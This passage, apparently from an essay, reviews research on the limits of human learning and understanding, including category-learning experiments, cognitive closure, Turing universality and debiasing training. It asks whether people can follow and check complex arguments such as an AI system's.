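Combining learners helps, up to a point. In theory, one could pool every computable learner and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Sterkenburg scores a predictor by adding a penalty of −log *p* for each digit, where *p* is the probability it gave to the digit that came up. If a learner starts with weight *w*, the pool's total penalty exceeds that learner's by at most −log *w*, however long the sequence. With a starting weight of 1/1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the pool's total is at most 10 higher. But no computer can run this pool, and if one could, Putnam's procedure would defeat it.

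A team, such as a person working with several AI systems, can catch patterns that each member would miss alone. But if a program could imitate the whole team, there is some pattern that the team would miss too.

Putnam's sequence is built by choosing each digit to defeat a known learning method, and there is no reason to expect patterns in nature to arise that way. The proof also concerns only guessing a pattern from examples. A person who can't guess how a sequence continues may understand it at once when told the rule, just as a few sentences can explain Kraitchik's way of factoring 2,041. Neither Putnam nor Wolpert showed that any pattern is impossible to explain.

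### Which patterns people find hard

Proofs that every learner has a bias don't show what the human bias is. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins measured part of it in a 1961 experiment, which *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) describes and repeats. Participants saw eight figures that differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size. They had to learn which four belonged to each of two categories by guessing and then finding out whether they were right.

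There are 70 ways to choose four figures out of eight, but many differ only in which feature plays which part. Apart from such differences, there are six types:

| Type | Example of a rule | Length of shortest formula | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares go in one category, triangles in the other | 1 | 44 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles go together | 4 | 85 |
| III, IV and V | Squares are separate from triangles, with exceptions | 6 for each | 122, 127 and 134 |
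| VI | No single feature or pair of features is any help | 10 | over 190 |

The trial counts come from the 1994 experiment, which had 120 students. The original experiment had only six participants but found the same order of difficulty.

Surprisingly, people find Type II easier than Types III to V. A person who looks only at the most useful feature can sort six of the eight figures correctly in Types III to V, but only four in Type II, which is no better than chance. Several theories in which people gradually learn what each feature suggests therefore predicted that Type II would be harder. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to attend to the two features that matter in Type II and ignore the third.

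In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed a simpler account based on the formula lengths in the table. A category's formula length is the number of times its shortest logical description mentions a feature. For example, "black and square, or white and triangular" mentions four features. Listing all three features of each of the category's four figures would take twelve mentions.

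Feldman tested this idea on 41 types of category, using pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in number, shape, size and shading. Participants studied examples and non-examples of an invented species for a fixed time, then classified every amoeba. They made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the category was longer. Their performance also depended on whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in performance. Feldman concluded that people find categories hard because the categories are mathematically complex, not because of a human quirk. In a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, he suggests that people choose the simplest category that fits the examples, as most would in the oatmeal example.

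Other researchers have questioned how far this holds. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a standard simplification method and found that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. The corrected lengths no longer predicted the right order of difficulty for the six types. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, found that Type II was no longer easier than Type IV when people could not easily separate the features of the figures. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered Feldman's result important but asked whether it would extend to other kinds of concept.

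The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. Type VI, the hardest type, has a long formula if we can use only "and", "or" and "not". But we can describe it in one short sentence if we count how many of the properties black, square and large each figure has, because the number is always even in one category and odd in the other. A new concept can therefore simplify a pattern that a learner would otherwise have to memorise.

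The human bias also slowed learning more than it prevented it. Of the 40 students who attempted Type VI, 36 learned it within 400 trials, which they could do by memorising eight figures. With 20 yes-or-no features there would be more than a million cases, and someone who could not find a short description would have little hope of learning them.

### How much people can consider at once

People may also miss a pattern because too many of its parts depend on one another. Earlier researchers had measured mental capacity by counting separate items. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring it by the complexity of the relations a person can handle. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and other colleagues looked for the limit of this capacity.

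In one study, participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. If a fertiliser works only on wet soil, that is a two-way interaction. If the soil's wetness matters only in warm years, that is a three-way interaction. The researchers chose these problems because people can't easily break them into smaller ones, so participants had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

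Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain this. The participants were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post about the study. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence fell along with their performance, so they apparently had some sense that the task was too hard for them. The university also warned that an overloaded person at work may switch to a simplified version of the task, leave out something important and make the wrong decision.

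People can get around some of these limits by grouping items into larger units, or *chunks*. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit of a young adult's central memory store at three to five meaningful items, but one item can contain a lot of information. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) called repacking information into richer chunks *recoding*. For example, few people can remember the digits 101001110010 after one look. Someone who knows binary numbers can split them into 101, 001, 110 and 010, remember these as 5, 1, 6 and 2, and then recover all twelve digits.

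Written notes help even more. A mathematician can prove a small result, write it down and later use it without thinking about its proof. This is how people manage arguments far too long to hold in mind, and how the engineer would have to work through her sixty pages.

Chunking and note-taking both have limits. A chunk is useful only while a person can ignore how its parts relate to each other, which is difficult in a five-way interaction. She must also recognise a pattern before she can form a chunk. Notes preserve only what she thought worth writing down, and her bias may already have affected that choice. Halford's participants had the data in front of them as graphs, so remembering the numbers was probably not their main difficulty.

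### When the numbers are on the page

People also make mistakes with patterns that involve very few variables. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman gave 173 MIT graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. All the students had studied calculus, and most had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% correctly read off when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest.

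Neither question needs calculation. The number of people inside rises as long as more enter than leave, so the store is fullest when the lines for entries and departures cross, in minute 13. After that, the store loses more people than it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end. The most common wrong answer for when the store was fullest, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when entries exceeded departures by the most. Similarly, 30% thought the store was emptiest when departures exceeded entries by the most.

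Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the *correlation heuristic*. People expect a total to have the same shape as the flow that feeds it. This is a clear example of an inductive bias, and it is often useful because many effects do rise and fall with their causes. It can also mislead people about public policy. At the time of the study, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes were removing them. Even if emissions had begun to fall, the amount in the atmosphere would have kept rising until emissions dropped to the rate of removal. Yet most adults in earlier experiments expected the amount to follow the same path as emissions.

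The researchers then tested whether the task was too demanding. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 and presented it as lines, bars, a table or plain sentences. Students given the shorter line graph did not do significantly better than the original group. On these two questions, the researchers also found no significant advantage for graphs over numbers, or for bars over lines. In a small test with 47 students, changing the story to water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars made no significant difference either. By contrast, the medical-test problem becomes much easier when people see counts instead of percentages.

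More time and effort helped only slowly. In another experiment, the experimenter told 32 students which of their answers were wrong and let them leave as soon as all were right. On the first attempt, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. By the sixth attempt, these figures had risen to 81% and 84%, but some students still had a wrong answer when the hour ran out. Since students could keep guessing, even those who succeeded may not have grasped the principle.

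Limited capacity cannot plausibly explain students' errors on the simplest version of the task. A store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. Students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. They had pencil and paper and could have kept a running total if they had seen that the question called for one.

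## Whether some truths are closed to human minds

The students who misread the department-store graph could have learned the right answer from a classmate in a minute. Some philosophers think there are other truths that no amount of teaching or effort could help people grasp. If this limit, called cognitive closure, is real, an AI system might one day produce a correct argument that people could never follow, however well it was explained.

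Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions that must hold for a truth to be closed to human minds. First, the obstacle must lie in the human mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because it is due to our location, and a cleverer creature in the same place would see no further. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, so a question that people never answer because they lack time or money doesn't count. Third, the obstacle must be complete, so that people cannot reach the true theory at all.

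### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that anyone who accepts modern biology should expect mysteries. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects our mental abilities to come with limits in the same way. Rats, for example, lack the concept of a prime number, so they never learn to run a maze based on primes, however long they train. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the creature, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy.

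Chomsky thinks we should be grateful for these limits, because a mind with no built-in structure could not achieve much. This fits the oatmeal example, in which a person with no bias could predict nothing about the next bowl. Chomsky (2020) adds that people should push against their limits while trying to discover them by experiment.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) defined "epistemic boundedness" as the idea that built-in constraints limit the kinds of problem people can solve, and so the kinds of thing they can know. He argued that any mind must have some structure, since unstructured things, such as bricks, don't have beliefs or learn. In his view, this structure limits which beliefs the mind can hold, so some truths are unthinkable for it.

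Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that the mind's structure limits thought but denies that any truth must therefore be out of reach. A limit on how a mind represents things need not limit which things it can represent. For example, someone who can write only the digits 0 and 1 can still write every whole number in binary, with 7 as 111. But someone who can write only fractions of whole numbers can never write the square root of 2 exactly, because it is not such a fraction. We know from biology that human thought has limits, but not whether those limits put any truths out of reach.

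A general argument of this kind also doesn't show that any particular question is a mystery. Chomsky doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, and Fodor claims only that he can't see how a plausible theory of the mind could guarantee that the mind has no bounds.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn did name a mystery. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. He argues that human minds are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces conscious experience:

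1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why the brain is conscious.
2. People could form a concept of P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience doesn't reveal how it depends on the brain.
4. Observing the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and nothing of that kind could make it clear to us why the brain is conscious.
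5. Theorising from these observations doesn't help either, because it introduces only the concepts needed to explain the observations.
6. So people cannot form a concept of P.

For step 4, McGinn asks readers to imagine any visible feature of a brain that would remove the puzzle, and predicts that they will fail. For step 5, he notes that people arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects made much smaller. If they extend what they see in a brain in the same way, they get more brain parts. No one sees experience when looking at a brain, so a theory that explains what people do see need not mention experience or whatever produces it.

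Critics came to call views like this "mysterianism". McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, objects that the label makes supporters sound like mystics. He thinks consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, perhaps even a simple one, since consciousness appeared early in evolution. He attributes the difficulty to the way people form concepts, so larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts from the same two sources. He leaves open whether any possible mind could solve the problem.

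Vlerick and Boudry reject step 5. They think McGinn has shown, at most, that people can't make intuitive sense of the explanation, and wrongly concludes that science can't find it. Newton's physics, Darwin's biology and quantum theory all conflicted with common sense, but scientists found them anyway. Step 5 is also weak because researchers need not rely on the brain alone. They can record a person's brain activity while she describes her experience, so experience does enter their data. McGinn could reply that such records show which brain states go with which experiences but not why.

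McGinn later proposed a more general reason for closure. He suggested that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that consciousness can't be broken up this way. Vlerick replies that some existing sciences don't seem to follow this pattern, such as epidemiology and climate science, which rely heavily on statistics.

### Stating a theory and finding it intuitive

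In their reply to McGinn, Vlerick and Boudry distinguish having a correct theory of something from finding a theory intuitive. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, call the first representational access and the second imaginative understanding. People can have either without the other. For centuries, people found Earth-centred astronomy intuitive, though it was false.

In the opposite case, the reasoning is easy to follow but hardly anybody can picture the result. An example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Sliding a square in a new direction makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a direction at right angles to all three of its own makes a tesseract. The tesseract has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final one. It has 32 edges, 12 from each position and 8 traced out by the moving corners.

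Quantum mechanics is the main example because physicists use it constantly and still find it strange. The theory gives each way something can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or complex. To find a probability, physicists add the amplitudes and square the size of the total. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two paths. If only one path is open, its amplitude is ½, so the particle arrives a quarter of the time. If both are open and the amplitudes are ½ and −½, they add up to zero, so opening the second path stops the particle from ever arriving.

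The calculation takes a few seconds, and experiments confirm predictions like this very accurately. But it's very hard to see how an extra path could prevent an arrival, because in ordinary life another open door only makes it easier to get in. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work in the field, said he could safely claim that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

Boudry and colleagues think Feynman's remark makes the limit sound too absolute. They distinguish hard limits, which we can't get past, from soft limits, where each step takes more effort. Quantum mechanics seems to have a soft limit. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Experts can often estimate an answer before calculating it and notice when a conclusion is wrong, though they may never have a complete intuitive picture.

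The two sides are closer than they sometimes suggest. Boudry and colleagues say Chomsky overlooks the possibility that science could advance beyond human comprehension, but his 2014 lecture describes such an advance. Newton thought it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space. Physicists accepted his theory of gravity anyway, and Chomsky concludes that they gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. Similarly, Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn overlooks the possibility of having a true theory without being able to grasp it, but he considered a version of this. In his version, people already had the explanation of consciousness but still felt baffled because they knew their brains and their experiences in such different ways. He doubted this because he thought that if God gave us the explanation, we would see that it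 solved the mystery.

The distinction leaves out two things that matter to someone judging an argument. The first is how well the person grasps the idea. A reader can see why a tesseract has 32 edges without being able to picture one, and that is enough to judge the argument. The second is whether the person knows that a theory is correct. If a program printed every possible page of text, one page would state the true theory of consciousness, but nobody would know which. People can rely on quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive because experiments have thoroughly tested its predictions.

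### Whether people can keep extending their minds

Boudry and colleagues also argue that it is a mistake to ask what an unaided brain can understand. People can't see X-rays, but they can see an X-ray photograph. They extend their thinking in a similar way, by using writing, mathematics and computers and by working together. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientists involved understand it collectively.

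In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They see that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at modest speeds, and conclude that people will never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then. The example is a good reply to anyone who infers from evolution alone that some truths are closed to human minds.

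Boudry and colleagues also claim that mind-extending tools are "combinatorial and open-ended". People can combine the tools, and what they learn with one combination can help them build the next. Newton, for example, explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain so fast that it never lands. Once people were used to the idea of planets circling the sun, Ernest Rutherford could use it to describe electrons circling the nucleus of an atom. That description was wrong in important ways, but it helped students towards a better one. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a mystery must show that no possible combination of present or future tools would bring people any closer to solving it.

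But an open-ended set of combinations can still leave things out. Someone who can write only fractions can add, multiply and divide them forever without reaching the square root of 2. She can get very close, though. The square of 41/29 is about 1.999. Similarly, even if human tools can never produce the exact truth about something, they may produce approximations that are good enough to use. Some new tools are also more than combinations of old ones. Mathematicians eventually accepted the square root of 2 as a number, though arithmetic with fractions could never have produced it.

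Science's record of solving mysteries is also weaker evidence than it seems that people can grasp every truth. A truth permanently closed to us would now be an unsolved problem or a question nobody had ever asked, so it would be missing from that record. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) starts from the limits of human language and asks whether mathematics shares them, since people ultimately formulate mathematics in language. If it does, one of our most powerful tools is less independent of the human mind than it looks.

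The arguments from biology and from bafflement don't show that any truth is closed to us, and Vlerick and Boudry admit that they haven't shown that none is. Boudry and colleagues also accept that a time may come when no one can understand some scientific theories. They quote the physicist Max Planck's observation that every advance in science makes the next one more difficult.

### Pencil, paper and enough time

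Computer science offers another argument against closure. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine modelled on a person who calculates with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, with suitable instructions and unlimited time and paper, could do the work of any other. A person can follow the same rules, so in principle she can carry out any computation an AI system performs.

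The physicist David Deutsch makes the more ambitious claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, according to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his views. In his view, an AI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ in kind from a person.

The argument is strong as far as computation goes. It explains why we differ from Chomsky's rats, which can't follow written instructions for testing whether a number is prime. It also means that a person could copy any basic operation a machine performs, and that questions no program can settle are out of reach for machines too.

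But the time and paper matter a great deal. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of them to produce one short word, or 200 billion in all. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years. At 500 numbers to a page, the model's numbers alone would fill 200 million pages. If she made one mistake in every million operations, she would make 200,000 before she finished the word.

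Even with unlimited time, she might not understand what she was doing. One contributor to the discussion of Deutsch says that in kindergarten he could have learned the simple symbol manipulations that all computation is built from. He could then have performed any operation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a step, he could not have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed that it was missing.

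The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The people outside take his answers for those of a fluent speaker, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

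Some of his critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* sides with the critics, arguing that when someone works with pencil and paper, any understanding must belong to the person and pencil together. Philosophers still disagree, but the engineer, who is in the same position as the man in the room, doesn't need to know who is right. If the system understood why the dangerous state was impossible and she didn't, she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

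Deutsch might reply that explaining something is more than following instructions, and that people are good at finding explanations that make long calculations unnecessary. They often do find them, as with Kraitchik's factoring method. But the universality of computation guarantees only that a person could follow every step, not that a short explanation exists or that anyone will find it. Chomsky makes a related objection to Deutsch. He argues that an endless search for better explanations need not cover everything, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

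### Thought that nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of completely alien thought makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered how we could recognise a creature's sounds or marks as language. We would have to work out what some of them meant, which would require assuming that the creature believed many of the things we would believe in its place, such as that it is raining when it is. If every attempt at translation failed, we would have no reason to think that the sounds or marks were language at all.

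Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be truths we could never conceive of. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk and reason but never understand general relativity. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we can't. McGinn agrees, and calls it "deplorably anthropocentric" to insist that reality must fit what people can conceive.

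Nagel's example shows that a whole population could be unable to grasp some truths. It is less effective against Davidson's point about complete failure of translation, because the nine-year-olds and the physicists could understand most of what the other group said. If Davidson is right, anything we can recognise as reasoning must have much in common with our own.

But this would not help with reasoning that can be translated but is enormous. If the engineer's sixty pages of English were sixty million, each sentence might still be clear, but nobody could read them all. Denying that an untranslatable process counts as thought would not help her either. If a program used such a process to reach correct verdicts on control software, she would still need to know whether to rely on it.

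In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe AI as having abilities that overlap with ours in some ways and differ in others, which is a less extreme possibility than Davidson's. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. They reject any single scale from less intelligent than a person to more intelligent, because there are so many kinds of goal and environment.

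In image recognition, for example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that it looks the same to people, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gives the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues against critics who took this as proof that such programs don't really recognise anything. The study found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. People are subject to optical illusions too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack intelligence.

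An absurd mistake or a brilliant answer is therefore poor evidence of how competent a system is at other tasks, which makes it harder to judge a strange system by the impression it gives. But a system can be strange without being closed to human understanding. Although researchers couldn't see the features that the programs were using, they could establish by experiment that the features were there.

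Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered, stranger even than octopuses, which must find food and mates as we do. This may be true of how AI systems work inside. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also allow that a system can act like us while working differently, and language models seem to be an example, since they learn from human writing. A reader may therefore find nothing odd in a model's text, even when the text depends on a pattern she would find very strange.

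### How long a decision can wait

The most important question in judging machines is whether people can follow an argument before they have to act on it. A truth that would take people thirty years to understand isn't closed to human minds in Chomsky's sense, but it is effectively closed to an engineer who has to approve her software by Friday. The swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe is a much less serious limit than a wall for science, which can wait, but it has the same effect as a wall on the engineer.

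Whether an argument is too long for people to check depends on their circumstances as well as their minds. Suppose each person can check ten pages a day. One person could check sixty pages in six days, but sixty thousand pages would take more than sixteen years. A hundred people could divide those pages and finish in sixty days, but their joint judgement would rest partly on deference, because each would have to take the others' word for the pages they hadn't read. A shorter proof, better notation, a good teacher or a machine that checks the steps could change these figures.

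McGinn believes that people can never understand the explanation of consciousness. If there were also correct patterns of reasoning that people could never learn, more time and more readers would not help. But nobody has a test for whether a pattern is one of these. If the engineer spent a month failing to follow one step, she could not tell whether she would never understand it or just needed another month. Either way, she would need some other reason to accept or reject the answer.

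## Whether unfamiliar patterns of reasoning can be taught

If a month of lessons could teach the engineer to follow the step that defeats her, she would not need some other reason to accept it. Psychologists have spent decades teaching people patterns of reasoning that most of us get wrong, and some of the teaching works. But it can work in different ways. Suppose a teacher explains to a class that small samples are unreliable. Afterwards a student may be able to:

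- follow the rule when somebody tells her to, as in an exam question about sampling;
- apply it unprompted to new material, for example by noticing that a restaurant critic went to the restaurant only once;
- find it intuitive, so that a conclusion drawn from three cases seems weak to her before she has thought about why.

A person judging an unfamiliar argument needs to use what she has learned without being prompted, because nobody will tell her which rule applies. If the pattern of reasoning has also become intuitive to her, she can read a sixty-page argument without stopping to apply a rule at every line.

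### Small samples

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, that larger random samples tend to resemble their population more closely. Participants read four pages about the law and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 or 25 gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue. The typical error (standard deviation) in the share of blue gumballs in a sample of *n* is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*), or about 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. Some participants also studied three worked examples from everyday life. The training took about 25 minutes.

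The 347 adults and high school students then wrote comments on short stories. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. People with no training used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers, compared with about 55% for those taught only the rule or only the examples, and 64% for those taught both. Of these statistical answers, 54% were good without training and 71% were good with the full lesson.

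However, the trained participants' test booklet hinted that the law of large numbers might help. The hint can't explain the improvement, because another group received the same hint and a one-sentence definition of the law, and did hardly better than people with no training. But this experiment measured only whether people could use a rule a few minutes after learning it, when prompted to do so.

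To test whether students would use statistical reasoning unprompted, Fong and colleagues questioned them under the guise of a telephone survey about sport. They picked 193 male students at random from a statistics course and called half in the first week of term and half in the last. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that the winner's exceptional first year was partly luck, which seldom lasts. Of the students called in the first week, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last. On a question about why nobody keeps up the very high batting averages seen early in a season, the share rose from 50% to 70%. Answers to two other questions did not improve, and the researchers could not say why.

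A term of statistics more than doubled the unprompted use of statistical reasoning on the first question, but most students still preferred explanations such as the player resting on his laurels. The course had only just finished, so we don't know how long the habit lasted.

In the laboratory, Fong and colleagues also tested whether training made people complain about sample size even when it wasn't a problem. They used seven problems in which the sample was large enough or its size was irrelevant. Training barely changed the number of mistaken complaints on four of them, but raised the rate from about 10% to about 16% on the other three. Most people had learned when the rule applies as well as what it is.

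A more serious limit is that the participants extended a half-familiar pattern to new subjects, which is easier than learning one they had never met. Fong and colleagues believe that people already have a rough, intuitive version of the law of large numbers, which children pick up because examples of it are everywhere. They also deliberately chose problems that some untrained people could solve. Even on the hardest kind, more than 20% of untrained answers were statistical. They warn that brief training may not help with problems that almost nobody gets right.

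### Two years of graduate school

Longer training can have broader effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry when they arrived at the University of Michigan and again two years later. One question presented a 35% rise in the number of bald eagles recorded in an annual bird count as evidence that they were becoming more common. A student could answer well by asking whether sightings of other birds had also risen, as they would have if more people had joined the count.

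Psychology and medical students became clearly better at problems about statistics and research methods, while law and chemistry students did not. Law, medical and psychology students improved on problems with the form "if P, then Q", including Wason's cards, but chemistry students did not. All four groups improved slightly, and by similar amounts, on a test of verbal reasoning, so a general gain in ability would not explain why they differed on the other problems.

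Lehman and colleagues think the students had learned what their subjects teach. Psychologists and doctors deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects, and lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, while chemists mostly study causes that always produce their effects. When the researchers repeated part of the study at another university, the psychology students improved less. The difference came entirely from students in areas close to natural science, such as physiological psychology, who improved little.

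This is moderately good evidence of unprompted use. The students knew they were taking a reasoning test, but no one told them which rule to apply, and many of the questions were about everyday life. The groups were small, though, with 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students in the two-year comparison. Students also choose their own subjects, and those who choose psychology may be more ready to learn about statistics.

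In an experiment by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, described by Lehman and colleagues, neither an intensive session on "if P, then Q" nor a course in logic improved people's performance on Wason's task. Brief instruction in how obligations work did improve it, especially on versions that people could understand as obligations. The logic course taught the exact rule that the task requires, but people gained more from a lesson that built on something they already did well, such as checking the drinkers in a bar. Someone teaching a truly new pattern of reasoning might find nothing familiar to build on.

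### Noticing that a rule applies

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people often fail to carry a skill from one task to another. Edward Thorndike found in the early 1900s that practice in estimating the areas of rectangles helped people little with rectangles of a different size and shape. Later researchers found that learning to solve one puzzle did not help people solve a second with the same logical structure but a different story.

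Professionals have similar trouble. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. Doctors, like patients, change their preferences between equivalent treatments when the results are given as death rates instead of survival rates.

Morewedge and colleagues attribute such failures to people not recognising the structure beneath an unfamiliar problem. The gumball experiments support this, since participants had to see that a statistical rule was relevant as well as know it. They used statistical ideas in 75% of their answers about slot machines and other obviously random events, 48% of those about matters such as sport, and only 33% of those about personal impressions, such as whether someone would like a college. When they thought to use statistics,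 they did so about equally well in all three cases.

Even so, in those experiments, training on one kind of problem helped just as much with the others. Fong and colleagues warn against expecting this in general. Their categories were very broad, and the test came straight after the lesson, while the rule was still fresh. In an unfamiliar proof or a long argument about software, a reader may know all the rules she needs and still not recognise where to apply them.

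### An hour's training and a cold day

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single short lesson could have a lasting effect. Participants either watched a video for about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. Both taught them about biases that affect intelligence analysts, including confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one considers).

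The video defined the biases and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. The game also tempted players into the biases, showed them how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The game included some formal rules, including the one people break when they think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Straight after training, the games reduced bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. In another test 8 or 12 weeks later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. These are impressive results for so little teaching, and they extended to types of problem that the lessons had not covered. But participants took tests just before and just after the training, so they probably had a good idea of what the researchers were looking for.

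Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that clue. They offered one of the games to graduate business students in Paris, who chose from sessions spread over 20 days. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the class, and no one connected it with the game. Only some of the students had played the game by then.

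In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and decides whether to race on a cold day. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, which form no clear pattern on their own. Another shows the temperatures of the races in which it did not fail. Students can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold only if they compare the two graphs. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The game had used Wason's cards to teach players to look for evidence against their hypothesis, but it contained no problem like this one.

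Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. That is about one more good decision for every seven or eight students trained. Students who had played 43 to 52 days earlier did slightly worse than those who had played within the last 11 days, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Because students picked their own sessions, the better decision makers might have played earlier. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, who were presumably more alike. The gap was larger in this group: 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the others. This is only one field experiment, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that researchers need to repeat it in other settings.

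This is the best result from these tests of unprompted use, and more than half of the trained students still got the case wrong. Trained students were also somewhat less confident in their decisions than untrained students who chose the same option, so there is no sign that the right answer had become obvious to them. The game may have done more to make students doubt their first impression than to improve it.

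### Learning to restate a problem

People make fewer mistakes about medical tests when they see counts of patients instead of percentages. They would benefit much more if they could learn to convert percentages into counts themselves, and it seems they can. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer successfully tested computer training that taught this in 2001. A later program for German high school students combined the use of counts with plenty of practice.

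The method is easy to extend. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty. A test flags 80% of the faulty parts and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. That makes 80 faulty parts and 90 sound ones, so a flagged part has a 47% chance of being faulty. The factory then runs a second test on the flagged parts. If this test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it flags 64 of the 80 faulty parts and 9 of the 90 sound ones. A part flagged by both tests therefore has a 64 in 73 chance of being faulty, or about 88%. Someone who understands the first calculation needs no new idea for the second, because she again divides the number of faulty parts flagged by the total number flagged.

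Medical students have made this extension. After a lesson on simple problems, with one test that could be positive or negative, they correctly solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems with one test that had three possible results. Taking a method further than it was taught is a good sign of understanding it. But the students knew they were solving probability problems, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would have thought to use the method in a clinic.

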